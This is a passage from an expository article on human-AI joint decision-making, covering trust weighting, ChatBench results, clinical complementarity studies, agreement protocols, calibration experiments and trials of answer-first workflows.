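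A person who ignores the overlap and trusts the system fully has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Both weights are then 1, so she simply adds the two log-likelihood ratios. With capabilities of 1 and 0.5, the formula becomes

*r* = 1.5 ÷ √(2 × (1.5 + λ))

Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers *r* from 0.866 to 0.671 and her accuracy from 80.7 per cent to 74.9 per cent, which is worse than the 76.0 per cent she would have managed alone. The table compares simple addition with the best possible weights, which a person with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 would use.

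| Overlap (λ) | Simple addition | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 76.0% |

Most of the fall comes from the system having less to add. When overlap is complete, even perfect weighting gets her only 76.0 per cent, because she can do no better than ignore the system. Double counting lowers the figure by about another point, which is a small effect but enough to make the system harmful rather than just useless to her. With simple addition, the harm begins when the overlap passes 0.75.

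Distrust limits the harm when the overlap is complete. If she gives the system only a quarter of its full weight (*b* = 0.25), her accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent instead of 74.9. When there is no overlap, however, the same distrust means she reaches only 78.3 per cent instead of 80.7. The best level of trust therefore depends on what information the system has that she doesn't.

A strong system creates the opposite problem. Suppose it has 20 cues, including all ten of hers, and alone is right 84.1 per cent of the time. If she adds her own evidence to its total, she counts those ten cues twice and is right 82.9 per cent of the time. That is much better than the 76.0 per cent she gets alone, but worse than copying the system's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, augmentation without synergy, when they averaged over many experiments, although the match does not prove that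 double counting was the cause.

In the model, a person who uses the best weights never does worse than either party alone, so any shortfall must come from how people combine the evidence. Kong and colleagues also show that a system that improves by using more cues drawn at random from the same pool has, on average, the same overlap with the person as before. Reducing the overlap requires a different kind of evidence. For example, a developer might train a system on the cases that people get wrong instead of on all cases equally.

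The model is a considerable simplification. People do not give the same weight to everything a system tells them, and they often react to one flaw in its reasoning. The model also assumes that the person and the system know exactly how strong their evidence is, which would be false for most people and many language models. The formula is most useful for showing which quantities matter and the direction of their effects.

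### ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then answered again with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker language model. The estimates use only 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, because the researchers needed both answers and a definite recommendation from the language model.

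Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent alone to 82.4 per cent with a model's help. Workers with GPT-4o got 85.1 per cent right, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4 per cent. Workers with Llama got 79.5 per cent right and Llama alone got 78.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups therefore did much better than workers alone (augmentation), but neither clearly did better than its model alone (synergy).

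Yet the workers gave the models' evidence only about a quarter of the weight that would be rational under the formula. The estimate of *b* was 0.285, and it stayed between 0.22 and 0.37 when the researchers varied one of their technical assumptions. The same workers also followed wrong advice far too often, as people did in the experiments with planted errors. The figures below follow from the accuracies and counts that Kong and colleagues report.

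| The model's answer | Number of cases | Worker's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 1,840 | 155 (about 8%) |
| Wrong | about 360 | about 230 (about 65%) |

When the model was wrong, workers also ended up wrong 65 per cent of the time. That figure includes people who were wrong from the start, so it is higher than the narrow over-reliance rate would be. Workers rejected the model's answer much less often when it was right, but right answers were five times as common as wrong ones. As a result, they rejected 155 right answers, more than the roughly 125 cases in which they were right despite the model's mistake.

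Someone can trust a system too little on average and still accept its errors. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a worker gives its answer a quarter of the proper weight. In log-odds, the answer should count for 2.20, but she counts it as 0.55. If she is 60 per cent sure of the opposite answer, her own view counts for 0.41, so she switches, even when the system is wrong. If she is 70 per cent sure, her view counts for 0.85, so she keeps it, although the full weight would have changed her answer.

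If she had given the system's answer full weight, she would have switched both times. When she is 70 per cent sure and the system disagrees, she always rejects its answer, even though it is right in about 79 per cent of these cases if her judgement is independent of the system's. When she is less sure, she accepts its answer even if it is wrong. Distrust of this kind protects people mainly on questions where they already feel confident. Someone who cannot tell good answers from bad ones should accept nearly everything from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, including its mistakes. Giving the system a rational weight therefore does not guarantee that people will avoid over-relying on individual wrong answers.

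The estimate of a quarter probably exaggerates the workers' distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of a model's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 separate attempts. In about 62 per cent of cases the model was right every time or wrong every time, so the formula treats its evidence in those cases as almost conclusive. The workers saw one conversation and could not know this record, so some of what the formula counts as distrust may have been reasonable uncertainty about which questions the model could answer.

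Telling people to trust the system more would have had mixed results. The researchers simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. With GPT-4o, workers had sided with the model in 70 per cent of disagreements. The rule did so in about 92 per cent and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent, still a little below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which apparently helped more than knowing the weaker model's record.

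ChatBench provides less evidence about correlation neglect. The researchers' preferred method put the overlap at about 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama, with more in mathematics and essentially none in moral reasoning. At such low levels, double counting does very little harm, whether or not people are aware of the overlap. A second method gave 48 per cent for GPT-4o and 37 per cent for Llama, reversing their order. The estimates of awareness differed just as widely, at 0.315 and 1, although both imply that workers took some account of the overlap.

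### Who is right when they disagree

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, avoid weights altogether by counting how disagreements end. If person and system give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and the person keeps it, working together has changed nothing. Any gain must come from the cases in which they differ. For a person who never abandons an answer on which both agree,

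accuracy together − accuracy of the system = share of cases in which she rightly overrides it − share in which she wrongly overrides it

A matching equation compares the pair with the person, using the cases where she switches to the system's answer. There is synergy if both her overrides and her switches are right more often than wrong. A person can improve on a system without being more accurate than it is, as long as she is right in more than half of the cases where she rejects its answer.

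In ChatBench, workers with GPT-4o ended up right 51 times when it was wrong, and wrong 89 times when it was right. With Llama, the figures were 74 and 66. (The questions had four options, so a few of these workers may have moved to a third answer.)

Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the system's. In the table, "wrong advice accepted" is the over-reliance rate in the narrow sense, and "right advice rejected" is the matching under-reliance rate. Both rates can be calculated from the counts in the paper, and all figures are percentages.

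| Task | Clinician alone | System alone | Together | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 9 | 84 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 14 | 59 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 15 | 63 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 15 | 66 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 22 | 66 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 36 | 23 |
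| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 10 | 19 |

Synergy appeared in the last three studies, the same three in which the clinicians were more accurate than the system. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system gradually makes people less willing to correct it.

The table better fits a different explanation, that clinicians in those four studies failed to beat the system because they rejected most of its good advice. They still resisted its bad advice, keeping their own right answers in at least 85 per cent of cases when the system was wrong. Committing to a diagnosis first may have made them stubborn, as may the use of a simulated system in all four studies. The X-ray result, the most impressive in the table, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

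Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than over-reliance in these studies, whereas the reverse was true in the mammography experiment described earlier. Warning participants in these studies about automation bias would probably have made their results worse.

### Dividing the cases

Joint judgement requires a person to look at every case and settle every disagreement. An organisation can avoid both by deciding in advance who handles which cases. When the system itself selects which cases to pass to a person, computer scientists call this learning to defer.

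Suppose 100 cases arrive, of which 70 are routine and 30 are unusual. The accuracies are invented.

| | 70 routine cases | 30 unusual cases | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 95% | 60% | 84.5 |
| Person alone | 85% | 80% | 83.5 |
| Each case to the stronger party | 95% (system) | 80% (person) | 90.5 |

Dividing the cases between the person and the system gets six more right than the system alone, even though the two don't consult each other. It also cuts the person's work from 100 cases to 30, a reduction that the definition of synergy doesn't include.

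Joint judgement could in principle do better. If the two parties' errors are independent and the questions have two answers, at least one party is right in about 97 of the 100 cases, and a person who could always tell which one was right would reach that figure. But both are right in only about 71 cases and they disagree in about 26, so the person would have to settle three quarters of the disagreements correctly to match the 90.5 that comes from dividing the cases. In the seven clinical studies, clinicians settled between 49 and 86 per cent of disagreements correctly, and only those reading spinal X-rays exceeded 75 per cent. This three-quarters threshold depends on the invented accuracies, but it gives an idea of how often people must settle disagreements correctly before joint judgement is worth the extra work.

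To divide the cases between the person and the system, the organisation needs separate accuracy figures for each kind of case, based on past cases whose true answers it has since learned. The overall figures of 84.5 and 83.5 are not enough, because they don't show that the person is much better at the unusual cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved a general version of this point in 2025. According to Campagner and colleagues' summary, a rule that uses only each party's overall accuracy usually cannot produce synergy.

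Collecting those figures takes time. With 30 unusual cases on record for each party, a difference between 60 per cent and 80 per cent could still be luck. About 100 would make it fairly clear that the difference is real, but since only 30 per cent of cases are unusual, that means recording more than 300 cases.

Someone or something must also be able to recognise an unusual case before anyone knows the answer. The sorting does not have to be very good. If it sends a fraction *m* of each kind to the wrong party, the number right falls to

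90.5 − 13 × *m*

so even if it misdirects a fifth of them, about 88 of the 100 come out right. Real mistakes are likely to be less evenly spread. The most dangerous unusual case is one that looks routine, because it goes to the system and no person ever sees it. If half of the unusual cases slip through in this way and the system gets 60 per cent of them right, the total is 87.5. If it gets only 30 per cent of them right, because they are the most misleading ones, the total is 83, which is worse than using the system for everything and getting 84.5.

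The figures can also go out of date. A new version of the system may be better at unusual cases or worse at routine ones. People who no longer see routine cases may lose the sense of what is normal that helped them with unusual ones. Bainbridge feared much the same for operators who only monitored. One precaution is to send a small random sample of all cases to both the person and the system. This would keep the person in practice and reveal errors in cases that only the system normally handles.

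There is little direct evidence that any of this works. Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy when the person and the AI divided the labour, but in some of the experiments they included, the two worked on different parts of the same task rather than on different cases. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test the idea.

An organisation could also combine the two approaches by leaving routine cases to the system and having the person and system work together on the rest. In the example, this beats giving the unusual cases to the person alone only if she settles more than 73 per cent of the disagreements correctly, since she would get 73 per cent right by always keeping her own answer. To do better, she needs to recognise when the system's answer reflects something she missed. A bare yes or no gives her very little evidence of this, but an exchange in which each side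 responds to the other's judgement might give her more.

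## Why exchanging judgements can pool what each side knows

Suppose half the patients sent to a clinic have a certain disease. A doctor examines one patient and finds a sign that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A system analyses a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen and detects a pattern that is nine times as common in people without the disease as in people with it. Working alone, the doctor would estimate the chance of disease at 80 per cent and the system at 10 per cent.

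The odds of disease start at 1 to 1. Her evidence multiplies them by four and the system's evidence divides them by nine, which leaves odds of 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. If she defers to the system, she ignores her own examination and gets the wrong answer, 10 per cent. If she averages the two figures, she gets 45 per cent, which is also wrong. Averaging also fails when both sides' evidence favours the same conclusion. If the system's evidence had also favoured the disease by 4 to 1, both figures and their average would have been 80 per cent, but the pooled odds would have been 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

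The doctor can get to 31 per cent without ever seeing the blood test. She only needs the system's figure of 10 per cent, which she converts to odds and combines with her own:

pooled odds = doctor's odds × system's odds ÷ starting odds

The division is needed because both figures already include the share of patients who have the disease, which should count only once. It makes no difference here, since the starting odds are 1. If only one patient in ten had the disease, the same evidence would bring the doctor to 31 per cent and the system to about 1.2 per cent, and the pooled figure would be 4.7 per cent. Without the division, the pooled figure would be about 0.5 per cent.

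### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula requires a common prior, meaning both sides gave the disease the same probability before looking at any evidence. A system's prior usually comes from the data its developers trained it on, which may not resemble the clinic's patients. Suppose only 20 per cent of the doctor's patients have the disease, but half the patients in the training data did. The sign she found would raise her estimate to 50 per cent, and the blood test would still bring the system's estimate to 10 per cent. If she assumes that the system also started from 20 per cent, she will read its figure as fairly weak evidence against the disease and settle on 31 per cent instead of the correct 10 per cent.

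The two pieces of evidence must also be independent, or the formula will count twice whatever they share. The doctor also has to know what the system's figure means. In the example, it is the chance that this patient has the disease, given only the blood test. If the system had also used the doctor's notes, or if its "10 per cent" were just a score that rises with risk, she could not convert the figure to odds and multiply.

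Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. Two parties with overlapping evidence can still combine it correctly if each knows what the other might have seen and how likely each possibility was. The classical theory of agreement starts by assuming that both parties know this.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfect Bayesian reasoners with a common prior cannot knowingly hold different opinions. Such reasoners have a probability for every possible state of the world and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. Suppose Alice gives some event a probability of *p*, Bob gives it *q*, and both numbers are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then *p* and *q* must be equal. Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of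 Agreement* that this holds even if neither has any idea what sort of evidence the other is relying on.

The proof starts with the set of all states of the world that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Alice's probability is *p* whatever she has seen within that set, so her average over the whole set is *p*. By the same reasoning, Bob's average is *q*. Both averages use the same set and the same prior, so *p* equals *q*.

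Aumann's theorem does not explain how two people reach the agreement it describes. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that they can do so by taking turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them after each announcement. If the number of possible states is finite, they must eventually agree.

Suppose, as in a standard kind of textbook example, that a patient's condition is one of nine equally likely types, and that types 3 and 4 are dangerous. From her examination, the doctor can tell whether the type is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The system's test sorts the types into the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9. The patient is type 1, so the doctor has narrowed it down to 1–3 and the system to 1–4.

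| Announcement | Chance of danger | What the other side can now rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 33% | Types 7–9, for which she would have said 0% |
| System | 50% | Types 5 and 6, for which its figure would have been 0% |
| Doctor | 33% | Type 4, for which she would now have said 100% |
| System | 33% | Nothing further: they agree |

The doctor gives the same figure twice, but the second announcement still adds information. If the patient had been type 4, the system's reply would have made the doctor certain, so her unchanged figure shows that the patient is not type 4. If the doctor and the system had each given their estimate once and stopped, they would have stayed at 33 and 50 per cent.

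Aaronson suspected that such conversations might have to be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and intelligent people still disagree. He proved in 2005 that they need not be. To agree within a margin ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, two Bayesians need to exchange a number of messages of the order of

1 ÷ (δε²)

If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, give or take a constant factor. The figure does not depend on how much either person knows, so two people with a lifetime of different experience need no more messages than two who have each read a page. Each message needs only two bits.

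The calculations are a harder problem. Aaronson found a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate the procedure, but he called it impractical. The computation it needs grows exponentially with 1 ÷ (δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion for the same margins.

Ideal conversation also looks very different from real conversation. Aaronson imagines Bob putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent and Alice replying that it is 90. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 on average, perhaps a little more or less depending on what else he knows. In an ordinary argument, she would do well to move him to 15. Since the length of the conversation turned out not to be the obstacle to agreement, Aaronson concluded that researchers should return to the question of why people's priors differ.

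### A protocol for imperfect reasoners

No doctor has a probability for every state of the world. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced perfect rationality with a condition that anyone could check against a record of past cases. An agreement protocol is a fixed procedure in which two parties exchange predictions or feedback until their answers are close. The simplest of theirs runs as follows:

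1. A case arrives. The model receives some information about it and the person receives other information, which may overlap.
2. The model gives a prediction between 0 and 1.
3. The person replies with her own prediction, which can take the model's into account.
4. They continue to alternate until two successive predictions differ by less than ε.
5. Both then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case.

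Conversation calibration is the condition that replaces rationality. It requires that, among patients for whom the model gave 10 per cent and the doctor replied with 30, about 30 per cent turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of figures, at every round, and for the model's replies to the doctor. (The full definition sorts the other side's figures into narrow bands and allows for some error.) Ordinary calibration is weaker because it groups together all the patients to whom the doctor gave 30 per cent, whatever the model's figure was.

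This condition requires a party to be right on average, given its own prediction and the other side's last one. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior meets it, but so can someone much less sophisticated, because it doesn't require drawing every possible inference from the whole conversation.

Conversation calibration means that each disagreement can be used to reduce the average error. Collina and colleagues measure error as the square of the gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. In the cases where the model predicted 10 per cent and the doctor replied with a calibrated 30 per cent, replacing the model's figure with hers lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. The reduction is always the square of the change in the prediction, here 0.2², or 0.04.

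If the two predictions differ by at least ε, the reply lowers the squared error by at least ε². While the conversation continues in at least a fraction δ of cases, each round lowers the average error across all cases by roughly ε²δ or more. Squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the two sides can keep disagreeing this much in that many cases for only a limited number of rounds.

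The theorem makes this precise. If both sides are conversation calibrated, then in all but a fraction δ of cases they agree within ε after at most *K* rounds, where

*K* ≤ 1 ÷ (ε²δ − β)

Here β collects the remaining calibration errors and shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Once β is no more than half of ε²δ, the limit is 2 ÷ (ε²δ), which matches the order of Aaronson's result without needing his ideal reasoners. For any round *k* that at least a fraction δ of the cases reach, the theorem also states that

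average error at round *k* ≤ smaller of the two starting errors − *k* × (ε²δ − β)

(The count of rounds is slightly generous. One of the starting errors belongs to the person's first reply, at round 2, which cannot already be more accurate than itself, so the gain really comes from the rounds after that.)

The theorem compares the outcome with the model's first prediction and the person's first reply, which she gives after seeing that prediction. It does not compare the outcome with what she would have said on her own, so it does not guarantee synergy.

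Conversation calibration also allows complete deference. Suppose the model is well calibrated and the doctor always repeats its figure. When both say 10 per cent, 10 per cent of the patients have the disease, so her replies are conversation calibrated. The two agree at once. The protocol reduces error only through disagreement, which it can't force, so their accuracy doesn't improve and her examination is wasted, as it was in the opening example.

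The guarantees are also weak at realistic margins. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 2,000 rounds. Collina and colleagues show that on the order of 1 ÷ (ε⁶δ³) cases, here a billion, are enough for a model to become well enough calibrated. Loosening both margins to 0.2 reduces these figures to 250 rounds and about two million cases. These are worst-case figures, and many conversations should be far shorter. The doctor and the system in the opening example would need three messages: 10 per cent, 31 per cent and 31 per cent. But a clinic that sees 5,000 patients a year can't rely on a guarantee that may require millions of cases.

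The requirement that both sides learn the outcome rules out some decisions. An employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a doctor may not hear what happened to a patient she sent home.

### Exchanging decisions instead of probabilities

Many people would rather say "operate" or "wait" than give a probability. A second version of the protocol allows this. Each side recommends the action that looks best on its own forecast, and they stop when, by each side's own forecast, the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available. The model must be told how much the person values each possible result of each action, but the limit on the number of rounds falls to about 1 ÷ (εδ) + 1, or 101 with both margins at 0.1, although ε now measures a difference in value between actions rather than a gap between probabilities.

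A recommendation leaves out how confident the other side is, which can matter to the decision. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which Alice has two pieces of information and Bob has one, and the meaning of each piece depends on the ones before it. In one version, Alice starts at 70 per cent in favour of an action. Bob's information brings this down to 55. Alice can now interpret her second piece, which brings it to 45, so the right decision is no. If they exchange only decisions, both say yes, and Alice never learns that Bob was close to changing his mind. Over all the possible combinations, they end up with the wrong decision a quarter of the time, however long they talk.

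Probabilities have this advantage only if they are accurate. Shi and colleagues also tested language models that each saw a different part of a maze and had to agree on a route. Asking the models to write out probabilities was often no better than having them exchange proposed moves. It became consistently better when the researchers corrected the stated probabilities using the models' past performance, so that the other model could rely on them.

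### Agreement that leaves knowledge unpooled

Two people can agree without learning anything from each other. Aaronson notes that if both ignored their evidence and said 50 per cent, they would agree before exchanging any messages. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even perfect reasoners gain nothing from exchanging judgements.

Alice sees one fair coin and Bob sees another, and they have to predict whether the coins show different faces. Whichever face Alice sees, there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob's coin shows the other, so she says 50 per cent. Bob says the same for the same reason, so they agree and stop. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet together they have enough information to know the answer for certain.

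Exchanging judgements can work even when the answer depends on a combination of facts. Suppose a patient is in danger only if he takes two particular drugs together, that half of all patients take each one, and that taking one makes a patient no more or less likely to take the other. The doctor knows whether he takes the first drug, and the system has a record of whether he takes the second. Before anyone looks, the chance of danger is 25 per cent. If the patient takes the first drug, the doctor says 50 per cent, and if he doesn't, she says zero. The system can infer from her figure whether he takes the first drug, so it can use its own record to reply with 100 per cent or zero and be right every time.

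In the drug example, each fact shifts the probability a little by itself, so the announcement reflects it, whereas in the coin example neither fact alone shifts the probability.

*Collaborative Prediction* turns this difference into a formal requirement called weak learning. It compares three sets of prediction rules: those that use only Alice's information, those that use only Bob's, and those that use both. If some joint rule beats a constant guess, at least one party must have a rule that does too, even if only slightly. This must hold for every possible distribution of cases, because the conversation keeps narrowing down which cases are still possible. The two-coin problem does not meet this requirement, since the joint rule is perfect but neither party has a rule that beats 50 per cent.

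The second requirement is that each side uses its own information well. In the cases where the system gave 10 per cent and the doctor replied with a particular figure, for example, no rule based on her own information should, in hindsight, have done better than she did. Collina and colleagues call this having no conversation swap regret, and under mild assumptions it implies conversation calibration.

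The doctor who repeats the system's figure passes the earlier test but fails this one. Suppose that the sign she looks for appears in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 20 per cent of people without it. Among patients to whom the system gives a 10 per cent chance of disease, about 31 per cent of those with the sign have the disease, compared with about 3 per cent of those without it. She could have used the sign to separate these two groups, but she gave both the system's figure of 10 per cent. To pool knowledge, each side therefore has to keep contributing its own evidence even when the other side's figure seems trustworthy, and automation bias weakens that habit.

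When both requirements hold and the exchange runs for enough rounds, the final predictions are, over many cases, about as accurate as the best joint rule in the chosen set. The natural choice is the set of linear rules, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add the results. Collina and colleagues show that linear rules satisfy weak learning. They also prove that the prediction ideal Bayesians agree on is always at least as accurate as the best linear rule, whatever the prior.

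This is consistent with the two-coin example. The best linear rule for predicting whether the coins differ is to say 50 per cent every time, and Alice and Bob do as well as that. The guarantee holds, but it does not help when the answer depends entirely on how two facts interact.

Earlier work on ideal Bayesians reached full pooling by restricting the kind of information people have. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement implies accuracy under a condition called rectangle substitutes, which roughly means that the more a person already knows, the less a further piece of information is worth to her. Two thermometers in the same room are substitutes, while the two coins are the opposite, because seeing one is worthless without seeing the other. Even under this condition, the procedure must run with a much finer tolerance than the accuracy it delivers. For an accuracy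 of ε, the tolerance is ε³ ÷ 1,000, which is one millionth when ε is 0.1.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) show how much two sides can lose by agreeing too early. They measure the difficulty of a joint decision by *C*, the smallest number of bits the two sides would have to exchange to decide as well as possible. They then construct problems in which both sides agree on an action immediately but earn a reward of only 2^(−*C*/2), on a scale that goes up to 1. When *C* is 10, the reward is about 0.03. Agreement can also be temporary, and in some of their problems the two sides would have to keep talking for longer than it would take to describe everything they had observed.

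In the coin game, Bob would know the answer if Alice said "heads" instead of "50 per cent". This is a reason to let people and systems exchange reasons as well as conclusions. But sometimes one side can't use the other's evidence, which is why Collina and colleagues restrict their protocol to predictions. A doctor may notice a patient's mood or smell but have no way to enter it into a program, and she could not read the millions of records behind the program's prediction.

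### Whether people meet the conditions

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* includes an algorithm that turns any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation calibrated, whoever it interacts with, but there is no such method for the person.

People's stated confidence often doesn't match how often they are right. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They made 100 judgements and saw the right answer after each one. They classified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, yet nearly half of their stated probabilities were 10 per cent or lower, or 90 per cent or higher. The researchers estimated that when the average participant said 90 per cent, the true chance was about two in three.

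Showing people the right answers did not correct this. The participants then practised with an image-recognition program that was right 94 per cent of the time, and later took a test without it. Those who had seen only the program's yes-or-no answers were about as badly calibrated as before, as were those who had seen its properly calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent. The only group that improved had seen probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate program. On average, when people in this group said they were 90 per cent sure, they were now right a little under 80 per cent of the time.

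This result fits poorly with the theory, under which both sides should be calibrated and learn from outcomes. People learned nothing about their own calibration from the figures that described the program most accurately, but the misleading figures helped them. However, the participants were beginners judging alone, so the experiment did not test how well calibrated people are when they reply to a system. A beginner would score very well on that measure by copying a calibrated system.

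In the opening example, exaggeration of this kind would make the pooled figure too high. If the doctor says 80 per cent but patients like this one have the disease only 60 per cent of the time, the pooled figure should be about 14 per cent instead of 31. A system with a record of her past judgements could correct her 80 to 60 before combining her judgement with its own, much as Shi and colleagues did for language models. But researchers often need 100 or more judgements to estimate one person's miscalibration. The participants also differed greatly in how they used the scale, so one correction for all doctors would fit many of them badly.

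People may also give the other side's figure too little weight. Kong and colleagues estimated that workers in the ChatBench experiment gave a model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, though that probably exaggerates their distrust. A doctor who did the same in the opening example would end up at 70 per cent. Repeating the system's figure might bring her closer to 31, but only by making her count the same blood test more than once. Unlike the doctor's second announcement in the nine-type example, the repeated figure adds no new evidence.

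Part of the guarantee holds even if only the system is calibrated. The proof in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* treats each reply as a separate step, which requires only the replying side to be calibrated. Over many cases, and apart from small errors, a conversation-calibrated system's reply is therefore at least as accurate as the figure the person has just given, however poor her judgement. Her next reply may undo any gain. She can be sure of keeping it only by accepting the system's final reply, which means deferring to the system, though to one that has taken her view into account.

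Perhaps no experiment has yet tested a full agreement protocol with people, and the closest ones from 2025 and 2026 each lack part of it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI gave one-shot advice and never responded to their estimates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes a real exchange, in which a person deliberated with two language models over three turns of up to 50 words. But the researchers assigned each model a side to argue, so the models' messages did not contain forecasts that anyone could calibrate.

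In the closest match, the person and the AI exchange sets of possible answers instead of probabilities. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a person proposes a set and an AI revises it once. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several rounds and reports a test with 50 online participants, who each completed 20 trials.

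Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI that had analysed a noisy version of the image replied with its own set of numbers. The participants saw the image again for half a second, along with the AI's set, and revised their range. The AI then updated its set, and the participants gave a final answer. After each trial, the program adjusted itself to control how often it left out the right number when the person had included it, and how often it failed to supply the right number when the person had missed it.

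The AI's sets strongly affected what people did. With one version of the AI, participants who had the right number in their range later dropped it in 5.1 per cent of trials when the AI's set included it, and in 35.3 per cent when it did not. With another version, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8 per cent of trials when the AI's set included it, and in 6.4 per cent when it did not. Some of these gaps may reflect the images, since a picture that misled the AI could also have been harder for the person. But the researchers assigned participants to versions at random, and people dropped right answers more often with the version that was allowed to omit them more often.

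Noorani and colleagues say that this was not an agreement protocol. Nobody had to state a probability, the exchange ended after a fixed number of turns whether or not the two sides agreed, and the procedure made no assumptions about how well the person reasoned. The trial compared versions of the AI with one another, so it can't show whether two rounds of exchange beat one, or whether the person and the AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

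## Ways of structuring the exchange, and what trials found

A hospital that wants its doctors to exchange judgements with a program must decide who answers first, how much the program shows, and what happens when doctor and program disagree. The theory of agreement leaves these choices open. Researchers have tried several arrangements, usually with an ordinary language model and a few test cases.

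### Who answers first

The simplest precaution is to make people write down their own judgement before they see the system's output. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea one sees. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on the screen may examine the patient only for signs of pneumonia. If she has already written "heart failure", the disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

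Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other forced pauses in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some of their 199 participants had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These pauses reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Ma, Chen and colleagues report in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2025) that the pauses also increased under-reliance.

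Answering first does not stop people from giving way afterwards. In an experiment of their own, Ma and colleagues had one group predict whether applicants would get into graduate school, then see an AI's recommendation with an explanation, then answer again. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer about half the time, although it was right in only about half of the cases. Their final answers matched 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations. (Some of those matches were people who had been wrong from the start.)

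*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. The trial recruited 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, to work through written cases based on real patients with help from a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. For each case, the doctors had to propose three diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose the most likely, and suggest up to three next steps. Of these doctors, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, pasted them into the program along with the case, and could revise them after reading the model's analysis.

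The doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average, compared with 82 per cent for those who answered first. This difference could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

That result does not show that seeing the answer first is safe. The model scored higher than doctors working without it, so any arrangement that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. With a weaker model, the same arrangement could lower their scores.

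Answering first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the figure to 723 seconds. A doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend an extra 19 to 31 minutes on them. Few doctors see 20 cases this hard in a day, but because of the extra time, a clinic might want to require doctors to answer first only where a mistake would be serious.

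#### When the system sees the person's answer

In the trial, the model also anchored on the doctors' answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in the text it received. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list of diagnoses included all three that a doctor had proposed for the same case 48 per cent of the time when the model had received the doctor's answers, and 3 per cent of the time when it had not.

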